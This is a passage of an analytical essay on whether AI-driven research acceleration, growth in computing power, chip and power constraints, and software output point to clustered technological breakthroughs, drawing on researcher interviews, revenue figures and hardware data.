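METR's result for Anthropic is compatible with the estimate of 9 per cent. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the feedback loop has about 0.56 of the strength it needs to sustain itself, so each gain leads to another 0.56 times as large. Together, these gains come to about 2.3 times the first. AI could therefore roughly double the pace of progress, but that progress would still depend on more chips and people.

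### Laboratory researchers and academics

People who work on AI disagree about how much further the loop can go. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

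Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

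Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. One student said most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. Two others thought AI would easily produce plenty of ideas, so the hard part would be checking them.

Company researchers may know more, because they use unreleased models and have watched earlier objections fail. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics have an incentive to play down rapid progress. One student said that anyone who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

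Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. One author alone devised the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted many of the answers into them. The study is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many researchers hold each view.

Events since then have supported the company researchers' view on speed. According to thezvi, even Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster of AI progress, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The academics' doubts about ideas are unresolved, because the recent gains are clearest on well-specified tasks. Compute was the constraint participants named most often, coming up in 11 interviews.

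### More chips, but not much cheaper ones

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Better chips account for a factor of 1.4, since computing power per dollar doubles every two years. The remaining factor of about 2.3 (3.3/1.4) comes from companies spending more money.

A hardware breakthrough depends on computing power being cheap as well as plentiful. At present rates, the total stock of computing power grows a thousandfold in under six years, but the cost of a given amount takes 20 years to fall by the same factor. A rich company can make up for high prices for a while by spending more. For the industry to keep up the present pace for three years, its annual spending would have to rise about 13-fold.

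Revenue has so far encouraged that spending. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Combined growth can accelerate like this without any company growing faster. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share increases. If Anthropic's growth then slows, the combined rate will slow too.

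AI chips are improving unevenly. According to Nvidia's figures, its B200 processor of 2024 does about seven times as many standard AI calculations a second as its A100 of 2020, but moves data to and from memory only about four times as fast and uses two and a half times as much power. Part of the gain comes from joining two large chips in one processor.

Memory matters most when a model is running. To generate each new token, the processor has to read much of the model from memory, so extra calculating speed helps little if the data arrive late. Serving many users at once makes better use of each read, but companies still need large amounts of fast memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of it, and they too need years to build new factories.

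Power may limit growth sooner. Between those two Nvidia processors, calculations per watt rose nearly threefold in four years, or about 1.3-fold a year. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and efficiency keeps improving 1.3-fold, electricity use would grow about 2.5-fold a year. Data centres that used 10 gigawatts at the start would use about 390 after four years, compared with an average of a little under 500 for the whole United States. Less precise arithmetic can save some of that power, but growth at the present rate cannot last long without a much better kind of chip or an enormous expansion of electricity supply.

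Local opposition adds to the difficulty. American developers cancelled data-centre projects worth $85 billion over three years, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

### Much more code, slightly more output

Programming is the easiest test of engineering automation because software needs no factory. If AI speeds up software design without speeding up finished products, it is unlikely to do better in physical engineering. The Next Web reports that Claude Code already accounts for 4.5 per cent of all public code submissions on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

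Finished products have increased much less than code. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. A 30 per cent increase is large, and some of the extra code may go into products that are not finished yet. But someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find users.

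Other businesses show a similar gap between using AI and benefiting from it. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent. The executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over three years, so they apparently planned to produce more with less labour.

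Slow adoption could hide real technical progress, as it did with electric motors, but not a breakthrough in automated engineering. Machines that built chips and factories with little human labour would make both much faster and cheaper to produce. New chip factories still take years to build, and the number of industrial robots was growing by only 9 per cent a year in 2024.

### Mutual support, mostly through money

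Whether software and hardware are advancing together depends on how hardware is measured. Algorithmic efficiency and the total stock of computing power are both roughly tripling each year, but computing power per dollar is growing 40% a year. The number of robots is growing more slowly still, at 9% a year.

Mutual support fits this pattern best of the four readings of the simultaneity assumption. AI revenue pays for more chips, and AI also helps directly with research, at least at Anthropic. The links to better chips and faster construction are much weaker so far. The fields therefore support one another but are not approaching their breakthroughs at the same time.

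There is no cluster of breakthroughs to explain as coincidence. A common cause remains possible, but the usual proposed trigger is AI that can do all the work of the researchers who improve it. That AI does not exist yet, so nobody can observe how soon breakthroughs in chips and factories would follow. Compression cannot be observed yet either, because it depends on the gaps between breakthroughs.

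Because these advances support one another, a slowdown in one can also slow the others. If spending on AI stopped rising, companies' annual purchases of computing power would grow only 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Software progress would probably slow too, because some of the best methods work only with more compute.
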